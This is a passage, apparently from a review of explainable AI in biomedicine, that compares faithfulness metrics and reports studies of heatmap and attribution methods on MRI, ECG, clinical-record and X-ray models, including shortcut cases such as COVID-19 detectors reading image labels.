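| C, A, B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52 |
| A, C, B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.62 |

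Of the three rankings, A, C, B is the worst for deletion and the best for insertion. During insertion, B contributes nothing once A has been added, so it makes sense to add C second. During deletion, removing A has no effect until B is also removed, so it makes sense to remove A and B one after the other.

### Predicting the size of the change

All these metrics use only the order of the inputs. Yeh and colleagues also test the attribution values themselves. If an explanation gives gene C a value of 0.20, switching off C should lower the score by 0.20. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of such predictions:

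infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I is a change to the patient's data, drawn at random from a set that the evaluator chooses. φ is the list of attribution values, and I·φ is the sum of each input's change multiplied by its attribution value. E is the average over all the changes. A perfect score is 0.

With every gene off as the baseline, SHAP gives A, B and C the values 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. These values exactly predict the effect of switching off C, or A and B together. For A alone they predict a drop of 0.25 when the real drop is 0, a squared error of 0.0625. Averaging the squared error over all seven combinations of genes to switch off gives an infidelity of 0.036. Another explanation, which gives 0.20 to C and nothing to A or B, has an infidelity of 0.071, twice as bad. But if the evaluator switches off only one gene at a time, that explanation's infidelity is 0 and SHAP's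 is 0.042. The explanation that ignores A and B would then score better, although the largest term in the formula depends on them.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity for one way of choosing the changes, gradients for another, and occlusion, which removes one input at a time, for a third. The choice of changes therefore partly determines which method scores best. A related metric, sensitivity-n, which appears in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023), removes groups of n inputs and correlates the sum of their attribution values with the actual change in the output. It tests whether larger sums go with larger changes, but doesn't require the two to be equal.

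Another approach is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complicated one. LIME, the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), creates many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits something simple, such as a short linear formula, to the results. The weights in the formula are the explanation. Its local fidelity is how well it reproduces the model's outputs near this patient, usually as a weighted sum of squared errors:

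L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where g is the surrogate, z is an altered copy and π(z) is larger the more closely the copy resembles the patient. A low value is good.

A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs without using the same inputs. The formula g = 0.1 + 0.5·A + 0.2·C omits gene B, yet it agrees exactly with the three-gene model for every patient in whom A and B are both on or both off. If the two genes always go together, no real patient's data would show the difference. Altered copies with only one of the two genes on would show it, but they would not resemble any patient. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that comparing outputs in this way assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.

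### Retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem of unnatural inputs by retraining. Their procedure is called ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top t per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
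3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for several values of t, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The score at each level is the drop in accuracy, acc(0) − acc(t), and a larger drop means a better ranking. Because training is partly random, the team trained five networks for every condition.

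A network for classifying everyday photographs was right 76.68 per cent of the time on intact images. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images still reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered images rather than from missing information. A second test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, so that the 12 useless ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as if these inputs had mattered, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

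The drawback is that the retrained networks are different models from the one the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations of image classifiers, points out that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features in a dataset than of whether it explains the original model. If A and B are co-expressed and the researcher removes A from every patient, the new model will learn to use B. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundant inputs can hide each other's importance, and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last of them is removed.

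In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo report that processing saliency maps after they were generated, without using the model or its data, often improved their ROAR scores, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. Blurrier maps tended to score better, both in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD. A laboratory could therefore get a better score by smoothing its heatmaps.

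### Randomising the weights

The model randomisation test has a more modest aim. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, wanted to know whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned at all. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and made a new map at each stage. They then calculated

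similarity( Φ(f, x), Φ(f_random, x) )

using rank correlations between the pixels and two measures of visual similarity. A high value is bad, because a map that stays the same when the network has forgotten everything cannot be showing what it learned.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces influence backwards through the network and keeps only the positive part, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones after the team had randomised several layers, but a bird was still recognisable in the map, so someone inspecting it by eye could easily have accepted it.

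In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on images with shuffled labels. In their medical example, if an explanation stays the same when the model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how a scan relates to the right diagnosis.

Passing the test proves little, since even a meaningless scrambling of the weights would produce a map that changed when the weights changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result also depends on the data and the task, so failing may prove less than it seems to. In its experiments, a network had to respond to one object in an image and ignore another. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A biomedical laboratory would do well to repeat the test on its own model instead of relying on a result from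 photographs.

### A number for one patient

A pathologist reviewing a slide needs to know whether the heatmap for that slide is faithful. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion, insertion, infidelity and agreement with a local surrogate can all be calculated for a single patient, because they require only the model and that patient's data.

ROAR scores an explanation method only on a whole dataset. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied it to recordings of brain activity from autistic and non-autistic participants. The test used an average map for each group and facial emotion, so the result did not show whether any one participant's map was faithful. The randomisation test evaluates a method on a particular network. Software can calculate how similar the maps for one image are before and after randomisation, but a low value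 shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

Published comparisons often average single-patient scores, and tools such as *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offer both the individual scores and the average. A good average doesn't rule out a misleading heatmap for the slide on her screen. A single-patient score is also hard to interpret. In the three-gene example, 0.2 is the highest comprehensiveness that removing any one gene can achieve for that patient, although it sounds low. She would need to see at least the score of a random ranking for comparison.

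### Inputs unlike any patient

Removing an input from a patient's data means replacing it with something else. A gene's value may be replaced with zero or the cohort average, and a pixel with black, grey or a blur. On a chest CT, air appears black, so a black patch over a nodule may look like a hole in it. The model's response to the patch then reveals little about how it used the nodule. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a classifier labels an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

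Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, which has fewer misleading edges, but use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can infer what is behind a small blur. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion, since deletion starts from the real image and at first stays close to it. For text, Dhaini and colleagues blank out random parts of the numbers that represent words instead of removing whole words. These methods are improvements, but the altered inputs are still artificial. Retraining the model on such inputs makes them normal for it, but also changes the model.

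The choice of replacement can also change which explanation has the higher comprehensiveness. The comparison above used "off" as the replacement, and the average was 0.25 for A, B, C and 0.20 for C, A, B. Suppose that the evaluator instead replaces a gene with its values in the population, where each gene is independently on in half the patients, and averages the results. Removing A alone still changes nothing, and removing A and B lowers the score by 0.125. Removing C, alone or with A, lowers it by 0.10. The average is now higher for C, A, B, at 0.10 compared with 0.06 for A, B, C. Each SHAP ranking has the higher average when the metric uses the same baseline as SHAP did.

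Yeh and colleagues allow several baselines at once, or one with random noise, which makes the result less dependent on a single arbitrary value. Someone still has to choose the baselines, but this isn't necessarily a flaw, because different users need different comparisons. A clinician may want to know why a patient's score is higher than a healthy person's, while a researcher may want to compare two tumour subtypes. But a report of the result is incomplete if it doesn't state the baseline.

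### Metrics that disagree

Disagreements like those in the three-gene example can also occur with other models. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They cite earlier researchers who concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

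Shanklin and colleagues themselves take a more favourable view. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response, and how to combine the judgements into a score. The metrics then fall into three groups. The first tests whether attribution values predict changes in the model's output, the second whether disturbing the top inputs changes that output, and the third whether the top inputs are enough to keep it high (or whether disturbing the others leaves it unchanged). A ranked list of genes doesn't show which of these claims is being made. They conclude that the metrics test different claims, and that the use of the explanation should determine which claim matters.

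Their example is the letters in which American lenders explain why they refused an application, but the idea also applies in the laboratory. If a researcher suspects that a model is using a particular gene as a shortcut, comprehensiveness directly tests whether the model needed that gene. A company that wants a cheap diagnostic test based on ten genes should look at sufficiency, because it needs to know whether those ten are enough.

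This answers the objection only in part. The intended use may determine whether to measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but it seldom determines how many genes to remove or what to replace them with, and either choice can change which method scores best. A developer could also try several metrics and report the one that looks best. Preventing this would require choosing the metric and its settings before seeing the scores.

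### No answer key

For a real model, nobody has correct explanations to check a faithfulness metric against. Hooker and colleagues write that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they would not need to estimate it. Human experts can't provide the correct explanations, because they would mark what ought to matter, which may differ from what the model uses.

Researchers can make synthetic data in which they decide which inputs matter, as in the test with 16 inputs. This is the best check available, and it exposed the fault in removal without retraining. But researchers know only which inputs determine the right answer, and the trained model may have learned to use something else. Inputs also overlap far more in real gene expression data than in a set of 16 artificial numbers. Comparing a method with a random ranking is also useful, but only as a minimum requirement, since a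 method that does no better than random can't be called informative.

In the three-gene example, the metrics disagree about the best ranking even though the whole model is known. They disagree because the format of the explanation, a list with one number per gene, cannot express "either A or B". Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps and similar attributions assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, which A and B do not. A low score may therefore mean that the method is bad, or that no such list could describe the model well.

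Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is practically unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to stop disproving methods with single counterexamples and to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input. An explanation would then only need to be faithful enough for its purpose. They leave open how to measure faithfulness and how much is enough.

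## How faithful explanations of biomedical models have proved to be

The first premise of the control argument is that an explanation reflects what the model computed. Researchers have tested this premise on models that analyse medical scans, heart tracings and hospital records. They compared the explanations with the models' behaviour, so the results do not cover the people who use the models.

Adebayo and colleagues raised early doubts with their randomisation test, which Guided Backpropagation failed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, later tested sixteen heatmap methods on MRI scans, and Guided Backpropagation did best overall.

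### Artificial tumours

An MRI examination produces several types of scan of the same brain. For one of their tests, Jin and colleagues generated artificial scans in which a round tumour represented a lower grade of glioma and an irregular tumour a higher grade. On the T1C scan, which doctors take after injecting a contrast agent, the shape always matched the grade. On the FLAIR scan, it matched 70 per cent of the time, and the remaining two types did not indicate the grade.

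A network trained on these images might still have learned to rely on FLAIR, so the team made test images in which the shapes in the two scans indicated different grades. The network was right 99 per cent of the time when only the T1C shape matched the grade, and never when only the FLAIR shape did. This partly answers the objection that a model may not have learned what the researchers planted in the data.

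The score for a heatmap weights each type of scan by its importance to the network. Because that importance was 1 for T1C and 0 for the others, the score is the share of the T1C heatmap that lies inside the tumour. Guided Backpropagation had the highest average score, 0.49, followed by Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, at 0.42. The other fourteen methods averaged 0.23 or less, with LIME at 0.05 and plain Grad-CAM at 0.02.

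These scores make the heatmaps look a little worse than they are. A heatmap that coloured the whole scan evenly would get a score equal to the tumour's share of the image, so 0.2 may be well above chance for a small tumour. Grad-CAM's coarse patches also lose points wherever they spill over the tumour's edge. However, the score is too generous in another respect. Because FLAIR has a weight of 0, a heatmap loses nothing for marking the tumour just as brightly on the FLAIR scan, which the network did not use.

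Guided Backpropagation may also have ranked first for a reason other than faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which would probably mark the outline of an artificial tumour whatever the network had learned. Repeating the randomisation test on this network would show whether that happened.

Jin and colleagues ran a deletion test on real scans of glioma patients, replacing the deleted parts with zeros and measuring the network's accuracy. They repeated the test with a randomly shuffled version of each heatmap and took the difference between the two areas under the curve as the score, so 0 means no better than shuffled. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.53, LIME 0.51 and SmoothGrad 0.48. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. At least some heatmaps therefore contained real information about this network.

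But LIME and SmoothGrad had been near the bottom in the test with artificial tumours. Across all methods, the rankings in the two tests were unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). The tests used different networks and images, which may partly explain this. They also score maps differently. A map does well in the deletion test if it finds regions the network needs, while the artificial-tumour test penalises everything it marks outside the tumour.

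### Other scans and other networks

Jin and colleagues tested whether a laboratory can rely on somebody else's comparison when choosing an explanation method. They ran twelve of their methods on a second task, detecting a torn meniscus (a piece of cartilage) in knee MRIs. All twelve scored between −0.05 and 0, so their heatmaps were no better than shuffled ones. The ranking from the glioma scans also did not carry over to the knee scans, although with only twelve methods the team could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

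The knee network was fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.79 on the test scans, but this does not explain the heatmaps' low scores, since a faithful map would show what even a weak network computes. A better explanation is that shuffled maps delete scattered dots, which can confuse a network faster than deleting a solid patch does. A heatmap that scores 0 may therefore still contain some real information.

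In 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared eleven methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, using everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images, including CT slices, retinal scans, tissue slides and breast ultrasound. They used three networks: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a transformer, which lets every patch of the image influence every other; and CLIP, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base but learned by matching pictures with captions.

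The team ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks. The metrics include insertion, deletion and infidelity, but also two measures of localisation and one of stability, so a stable method can rank high without being especially faithful. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 and second from last on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP, so a change in training alone changed which method ranked first.

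The table shows some of these results beside those of Jin and colleagues. Integrated Gradients, in the last row, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Higher scores are better in the first two columns, and lower ranks are better in the other three.

| Method | Real gliomas, gain over shuffled map | Artificial tumours, share inside tumour | CT, ResNet-50, average rank | CT, ViT-Base, average rank | CT, CLIP, average rank |
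|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.49 | 5.39 | 4.33 | 5.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.03 | 5.78 | 7.33 | 7.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.02 | 7.78 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | 0.22 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.22 | 6.06 | 6.17 | 6.50 |

Awkwardly, the only row without a poor result belongs to the method that failed the randomisation test.

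The best methods also lead by small margins. The ranks of eleven methods always average 6, and the best two on CT slices with ResNet-50 had average ranks of 4.83. Kowsar and colleagues use their results to write a guide that recommends a method for each network and type of image, but they warn readers to verify the choice on their own network and data. The recommendation for ultrasound is based on a single dataset with 156 test images.

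Infidelity barely differed between methods, while stability differed nearly tenfold, and the team concludes that stability mainly separates the methods. This finding needs particular caution because they rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before measuring anything, and infidelity depends on the actual size of the attribution values. The same rescaling would turn SHAP values of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 for three genes into 1, 1 and 0, as if the third gene had no effect. The similar infidelity scores may therefore be a poor measure of how faithful the methods were.

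In her thesis, Metsch reaches a more favourable conclusion using BenchXAI, a system for comparing explanation methods on clinical, image, signal and molecular data. BenchXAI repeats each comparison over many random divisions of the data into training and test sets, so the result doesn't depend on a single division. DeepLift, DeepLiftShap, GradientShap and Integrated Gradients performed consistently well across the types of data, while the performance of some other methods varied widely.

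These four methods are similar, since each compares the input with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the inputs. Jin and colleagues tested three of them, which scored only 0.16 to 0.18 on the real glioma scans, far behind LIME. Both results can be right if the measures differ. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applies 20 metrics to 17 methods and warns that conflicting metrics can make such rankings unreliable. Its top-ranked method was Expected Gradients, which is not one of these four.

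### Nearly identical images and retrained networks

A radiologist would expect a model's explanation to stay roughly the same when two scans of the same patient differ slightly in contrast or noise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) tested the robustness of ten explanation methods on eight networks, using images of skin lesions, retinas and children's chests.

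In their harshest test, the team used software to adjust the image step by step so that the pixels ranked highest in the original heatmap would lose importance. No pixel could change by more than 2/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see, and the predicted diagnosis had to stay the same. The team then compared the old and new heatmaps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical.

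For skin images on ResNet-50, maps made from plain gradients kept a similarity of only 0.29, and SmoothGrad maps kept 0.62. Some combinations of method, network and image type were much more stable. AttnLRP, a method designed for transformers, reached 1.00 for retinal scans on one network but 0.53 for chest X-rays on another.

A map may change and still be faithful, because the test required the same diagnosis but not the same probability. The probability could fall from 95 per cent to 60 per cent, and a faithful map might then have to change. Laboratories also don't normally face software designed to spoil their heatmaps. The result matters more to an auditor, because a developer could use the same technique to make a biased model's explanations look respectable.

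Repetto and colleagues also degraded the skin images in ordinary ways. Lowering the contrast reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only from 91 to 90 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps barely changed (0.92), while SmoothGrad's changed a lot (0.62). On ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, the order reversed, with Grad-CAM at 0.60 and SmoothGrad at 0.82. JPEG compression cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 77 per cent, so those maps may have changed partly because the network was working differently.

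How a network is trained can also change how it works. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, studied this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 ECGs, each condensed into a single typical heartbeat, and trained convolutional networks to recognise nine diagnostic classes. Every network had an AUC above 0.95. The team then applied 12 attribution methods.

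After the networks were retrained from different random starting points, most methods gave explanations that correlated only moderately with the earlier ones, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65. The methods may be noisy, or the networks may have learned to recognise the same disease in different ways. In the second case the explanations could all be faithful, but what a cardiologist learned about heart disease from one of them might apply only to that training run.

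The maps from different methods also correlated poorly with one another. When Arends and colleagues randomised the model's weights, the maps quickly stopped resembling the originals, but for some methods the correlation never reached zero. Part of what those methods marked must therefore have come from the shape of the heartbeat or the method itself. A method that always marked the tall spike in the middle of a beat, for example, would produce the same map after randomisation, and that map might look sensible to a cardiologist.

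To handle disagreement between explanation methods, Metsch combined several methods' explanations of an ECG classifier and kept what the majority marked, which makes the explanation more stable. Majority voting can remove errors that the methods make independently, but not errors they share, such as an unsuitable baseline.

### Hospital records and genes

Patient records and gene measurements don't have neighbouring pixels as images do, and users usually see a short list of factors instead of a heatmap. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, examined such lists for two tasks, each with a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. The models predicted whether an adult on a hospital ward would deteriorate within eight hours, or whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The team explained both kinds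 of model with SHAP. For the neural networks they also used deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

A doctor would usually see the same top factor whichever explanation they read, but almost never the same top three. For deterioration, all the explanations had the same top factor for 84 per cent of patients, the same top two, in either order, for 20 per cent, and the same top three for less than 3 per cent. For readmission, they had the same top factor for 55 per cent and the same top two for less than 1 per cent.

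This comparison mixes two kinds of disagreement. The neural network and the trees may have used different factors, in which case their explanations should differ. Vital signs also rise and fall together, so two explanations can list different signs but describe much the same problem.

The team made a cleaner comparison by checking the explanations against the hospital's alarm system, which had recorded the measurement that set off each alarm. Administrative facts, such as how long the patient had been in hospital, can't set off an alarm, but SHAP ranked one of them first for 13 per cent of the correctly predicted alarms when it explained the neural network, and for 37 per cent when it explained the trees. Deep Taylor decomposition did so for 2.7 per cent with the same kind of neural network.

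The alarm records show what happened to the patient, so they test explanation correctness and don't establish that SHAP was the less faithful method. The model may well have relied on length of stay, in which case SHAP correctly ranked it first. A nurse deciding what to do next would still learn more from the oxygen level.

Attribution is difficult for gene-expression models because they may have thousands of inputs, many of them correlated. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on non-biological data, in controlled settings where they knew the right explanation. Correlation between inputs affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did, and the results got worse as the number of inputs grew, especially for LIME. Good results on a dozen blood values therefore don't show that a method will be reliable when it is used to produce a list of genes.

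A laboratory can test explanations on its own data by keeping the patients' real expression values, which preserves their correlations, and inventing a label that depends on five chosen genes. It then trains a model on this label and checks whether the explanation recovers the five. Because the model may have learned a co-expressed gene instead of a chosen one, the laboratory also needs samples in which the two genes point to different labels, like the contradictory T1C and FLAIR scans. The approach extends to DNA, where the label would depend on a short sequence, and to protein networks, where it would depend on a small group of connected proteins.

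### Written reasons

A written explanation doesn't score pixels or genes, so researchers can't delete them in order of importance. In the earlier example, a vision-language model reported pneumonia and gave a cloudy area in the lung as its reason. A researcher can test this explanation by covering that area and asking again. If the model still reports pneumonia, it did not need the area to reach that answer, though it may now be using another sign in the image.

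She can also test an explanation by introducing a cause herself. She takes an X-ray that the model classifies as normal and adds a sentence to the request form saying that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia. If the diagnosis changes to pneumonia, the sentence caused the change, because the image is the same. A faithful explanation would then mention the doctor's suspicion, not just a cloudy area in the image.

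This test can expose an unfaithful reason more easily than it can confirm a faithful one. A model that mentions the doctor's suspicion may just be repeating what was on the form. The test also covers only the influences the researcher thought to plant, and a model's explanation might leave out its use of a hint but describe its use of the image accurately.

### From an average to one patient

Scores varied widely between images. On the artificial tumours, Guided Backpropagation averaged 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so scores of 0.3 and 0.7 were both unremarkable. DeepLift averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.23.

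The results for the knee scans show that an average score can be a poor guide to individual patients. The network receives three views of each knee, and Jin and colleagues measured how much each view contributed to its performance over all patients. They then scored how closely each patient's heatmaps matched that ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. LIME had one of the two highest averages, 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Random rankings would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.64. LIME was therefore better than chance on average, but its scores varied almost as much between patients as random ones would. Some of this variation may reflect real differences, since the network could depend on a different view for a particular knee.

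Many of the averages also leave out patients for whom the model was wrong. Experts most need explanations for these patients, because they are in the loop to catch the model's errors. Kowsar and colleagues tested only images that the network had classified correctly, because they considered explanations more stable for those images. Brankovic and colleagues checked their explanations against the alarm records only for correct predictions. Metsch found that her combined ECG explanations differed significantly between true and false positives. This could help a developer find out why a model fails, but it doesn't show that a cardiologist could recognise a false positive from a single explanation, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap heavily.

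None of the methods in these studies proved faithful across all the models and types of data. The glioma results justify some confidence that a well-chosen method will find regions that matter to a particular network if someone has tested it on that network and on similar scans, but even then the heatmap for the next patient could be wrong. The knee results are a reason to test before using any heatmap, because a doctor could not have known from looking at those maps that shuffled ones would have done as well.

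## Plausibility: checking an explanation against known biology

Heatmaps and gene lists rarely come with a faithfulness score, but an expert can compare them with what she knows. A radiologist checks whether the map marks the lungs, and a cancer researcher checks whether the top genes have a known role in tumours. Goh and colleagues include this check in their minimum standard for laboratories. The second premise of the control argument is that the expert can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one, and it largely depends on this check. But the check measures plausibility, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful.

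### Four combinations

A classifier might predict from gene expression whether a sample comes from a tumour, and an explanation of its prediction might rank one gene far above the rest. The explanation is plausible if that gene is *TP53*, which is mutated in many kinds of tumour, and implausible if nobody has ever linked the gene to cancer.

| Explanation | What the expert should conclude | What she is likely to conclude |
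|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The model uses known biology, though it can still be wrong about this sample | The output is right |
| Faithful and implausible | The model uses a shortcut, or biology that nobody has described yet | The model is faulty |
| Unfaithful and plausible | Nothing about the model | The output is right |
| Unfaithful and implausible | Nothing about the model | The model is faulty |

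The last column has only two different entries because the expert sees which gene the explanation names, not how the model computed its prediction. If a faithful and an unfaithful explanation both name *TP53*, she can't tell them apart. She may also prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one, as doctors did in one experiment.

How much an expert learns from the check depends on the explanation method, even if her own knowledge stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut. A faithful method gives plausible explanations for 90 per cent of the 80 sound classifiers and 10 per cent of the other 20. The expert then passes 72 sound classifiers and 2 that rely on a shortcut, so fewer than 3 per cent of those she passes are faulty. Now suppose that the method gives a plausible explanation 80 per cent of the time whatever the classifier computes,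 as an edge detector might if tumours have sharp outlines. She then passes 64 sound classifiers and 16 that rely on a shortcut, so 20 per cent are faulty, the same share as before the check.

### Discoveries look wrong at first

A clinician loses little by distrusting an unfamiliar explanation, because she wants the model to use signs of disease that she can verify. But a researcher often uses the model to find something new, which won't fit the literature. Suppose her classifier's top 20 genes consist of 12 with a known role in the disease, 5 artefacts and 3 real discoveries. If she keeps only the genes that make sense, she removes the discoveries along with the artefacts and is left with the 12 genes whose role was already known.

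She could follow up all eight unfamiliar genes in the laboratory, but that could take years, and *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis* points out that a wrong choice can damage the career of the researcher who does the work. Choosing a familiar gene is sensible for her, even if biologists learn less overall when everyone does it.

The literature is also a very uneven standard of comparison. In 2014, *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reported that more than a third of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, compares this to the street light effect, the habit of searching only where searching is easiest. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, could predict the number of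 publications about a gene from a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties and from what was known about related genes in laboratory animals.

Researchers also drop understudied genes that their own experiments have found. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examined experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, and concluded that understudied genes disappear after the experiment is completed and before the results are reported. Later studies that cite these experiments also ignore those genes. The same analysis found that publications on understudied genes may even collect more citations, so fear of obscurity may be a poor reason to leave them out.

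None of this research concerned explanations of AI models, but a researcher reading a list of genes ranked by SHAP faces the same choice. Almost any well-studied gene will look plausible on the list because some paper links it to cancer, while an obscure gene has no such paper, whatever its role in the cell. Checking the list against known biology therefore partly measures how much each gene has been studied.

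Checking an explanation against known biology could even favour shortcuts. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues than well-studied ones. A housekeeping gene whose expression varies with the batch may therefore have more literature behind it than a gene that matters only in the tissue the researcher is studying.

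A fairer check would compare the model's top-ranked genes with random genes that have similar numbers of publications. If seven of the model's top ten have a published link to the disease, and so do six of ten random ones, the match with the literature is weak evidence that the model has learned any biology.

### Letters on a chest X-ray

The check works best when the expert can rule out a feature completely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. The groups had trained these networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites,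 and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

The team then made saliency maps. Some marked the lungs, but many marked the letters labelling the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. Others marked arrows, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders. Printed letters are not a sign of COVID-19, so the maps suggested that the model was using a shortcut.

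As well as examining the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, swapping the letters raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and only four of the random patches had a larger effect. In the positive image, it lowered the log odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, also raised the score. These edits changed the model's input directly, so this evidence doesn't depend on the maps being faithful.

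The maps alone would have been less convincing, because a doctor who happened to see one that marked the lungs could have approved the model. The maps also marked the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The team attributes this to differences in how patients were positioned. That explanation is plausible but untested, since their experiments covered only the letters and the shoulders.

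The researchers also had a reason to look for a shortcut, because the networks had failed on the Spanish images. A shortcut will not always cause such a failure. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a model that used either as a shortcut might still do well at a new hospital.

Another approach is to search the data for shortcuts before there is a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* presents networks that each detect one kind of difference between images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The networks can detect only the kinds of shortcut they were built for.

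### Stains from different hospitals

Shortcuts in tissue slides can be hard to see. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data, contains slides from many hospitals, which prepare, stain and scan tissue in different ways. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers, and it stayed above 0.85 after software evened out the stain colours.

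If hospitals treat different kinds of patients, a model can use the hospital to predict something about the patient. To measure this, the team trained networks to predict 58 features and tested each network in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from the same hospital can appear in both the training and the test data. In preserved-site cross-validation, all of a hospital's slides are in one or the other. The networks predicted 56 of the features successfully in the ordinary test. In the preserved-site test, performance fell for 51 of these 56 and was no better than chance for 20. For the ancestry of breast cancer patients, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507.

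Howard and colleagues found this by dividing the data differently. Heatmaps would probably have been little help, because the stain colours the tumour as well as the tissue around it. Even a faithful heatmap of a model that responds to the stain can therefore mark the tumour, where the pathologist would expect a good model to look.

Judging whether the prediction itself made sense would not have helped either. Pathologists don't normally read gene mutations from a stained slide, so a network that can do this has either found something new or is using a shortcut. In head and neck cancer, the prediction of *TP53* mutations hardly changed in the preserved-site test, while the AUC for *RHOA* mutations fell from 0.733 to 0.470. Nobody could have predicted from the biology that these two results would differ. Some of the mutations were rare, though, and the team accepts that chance may explain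 part of such declines.

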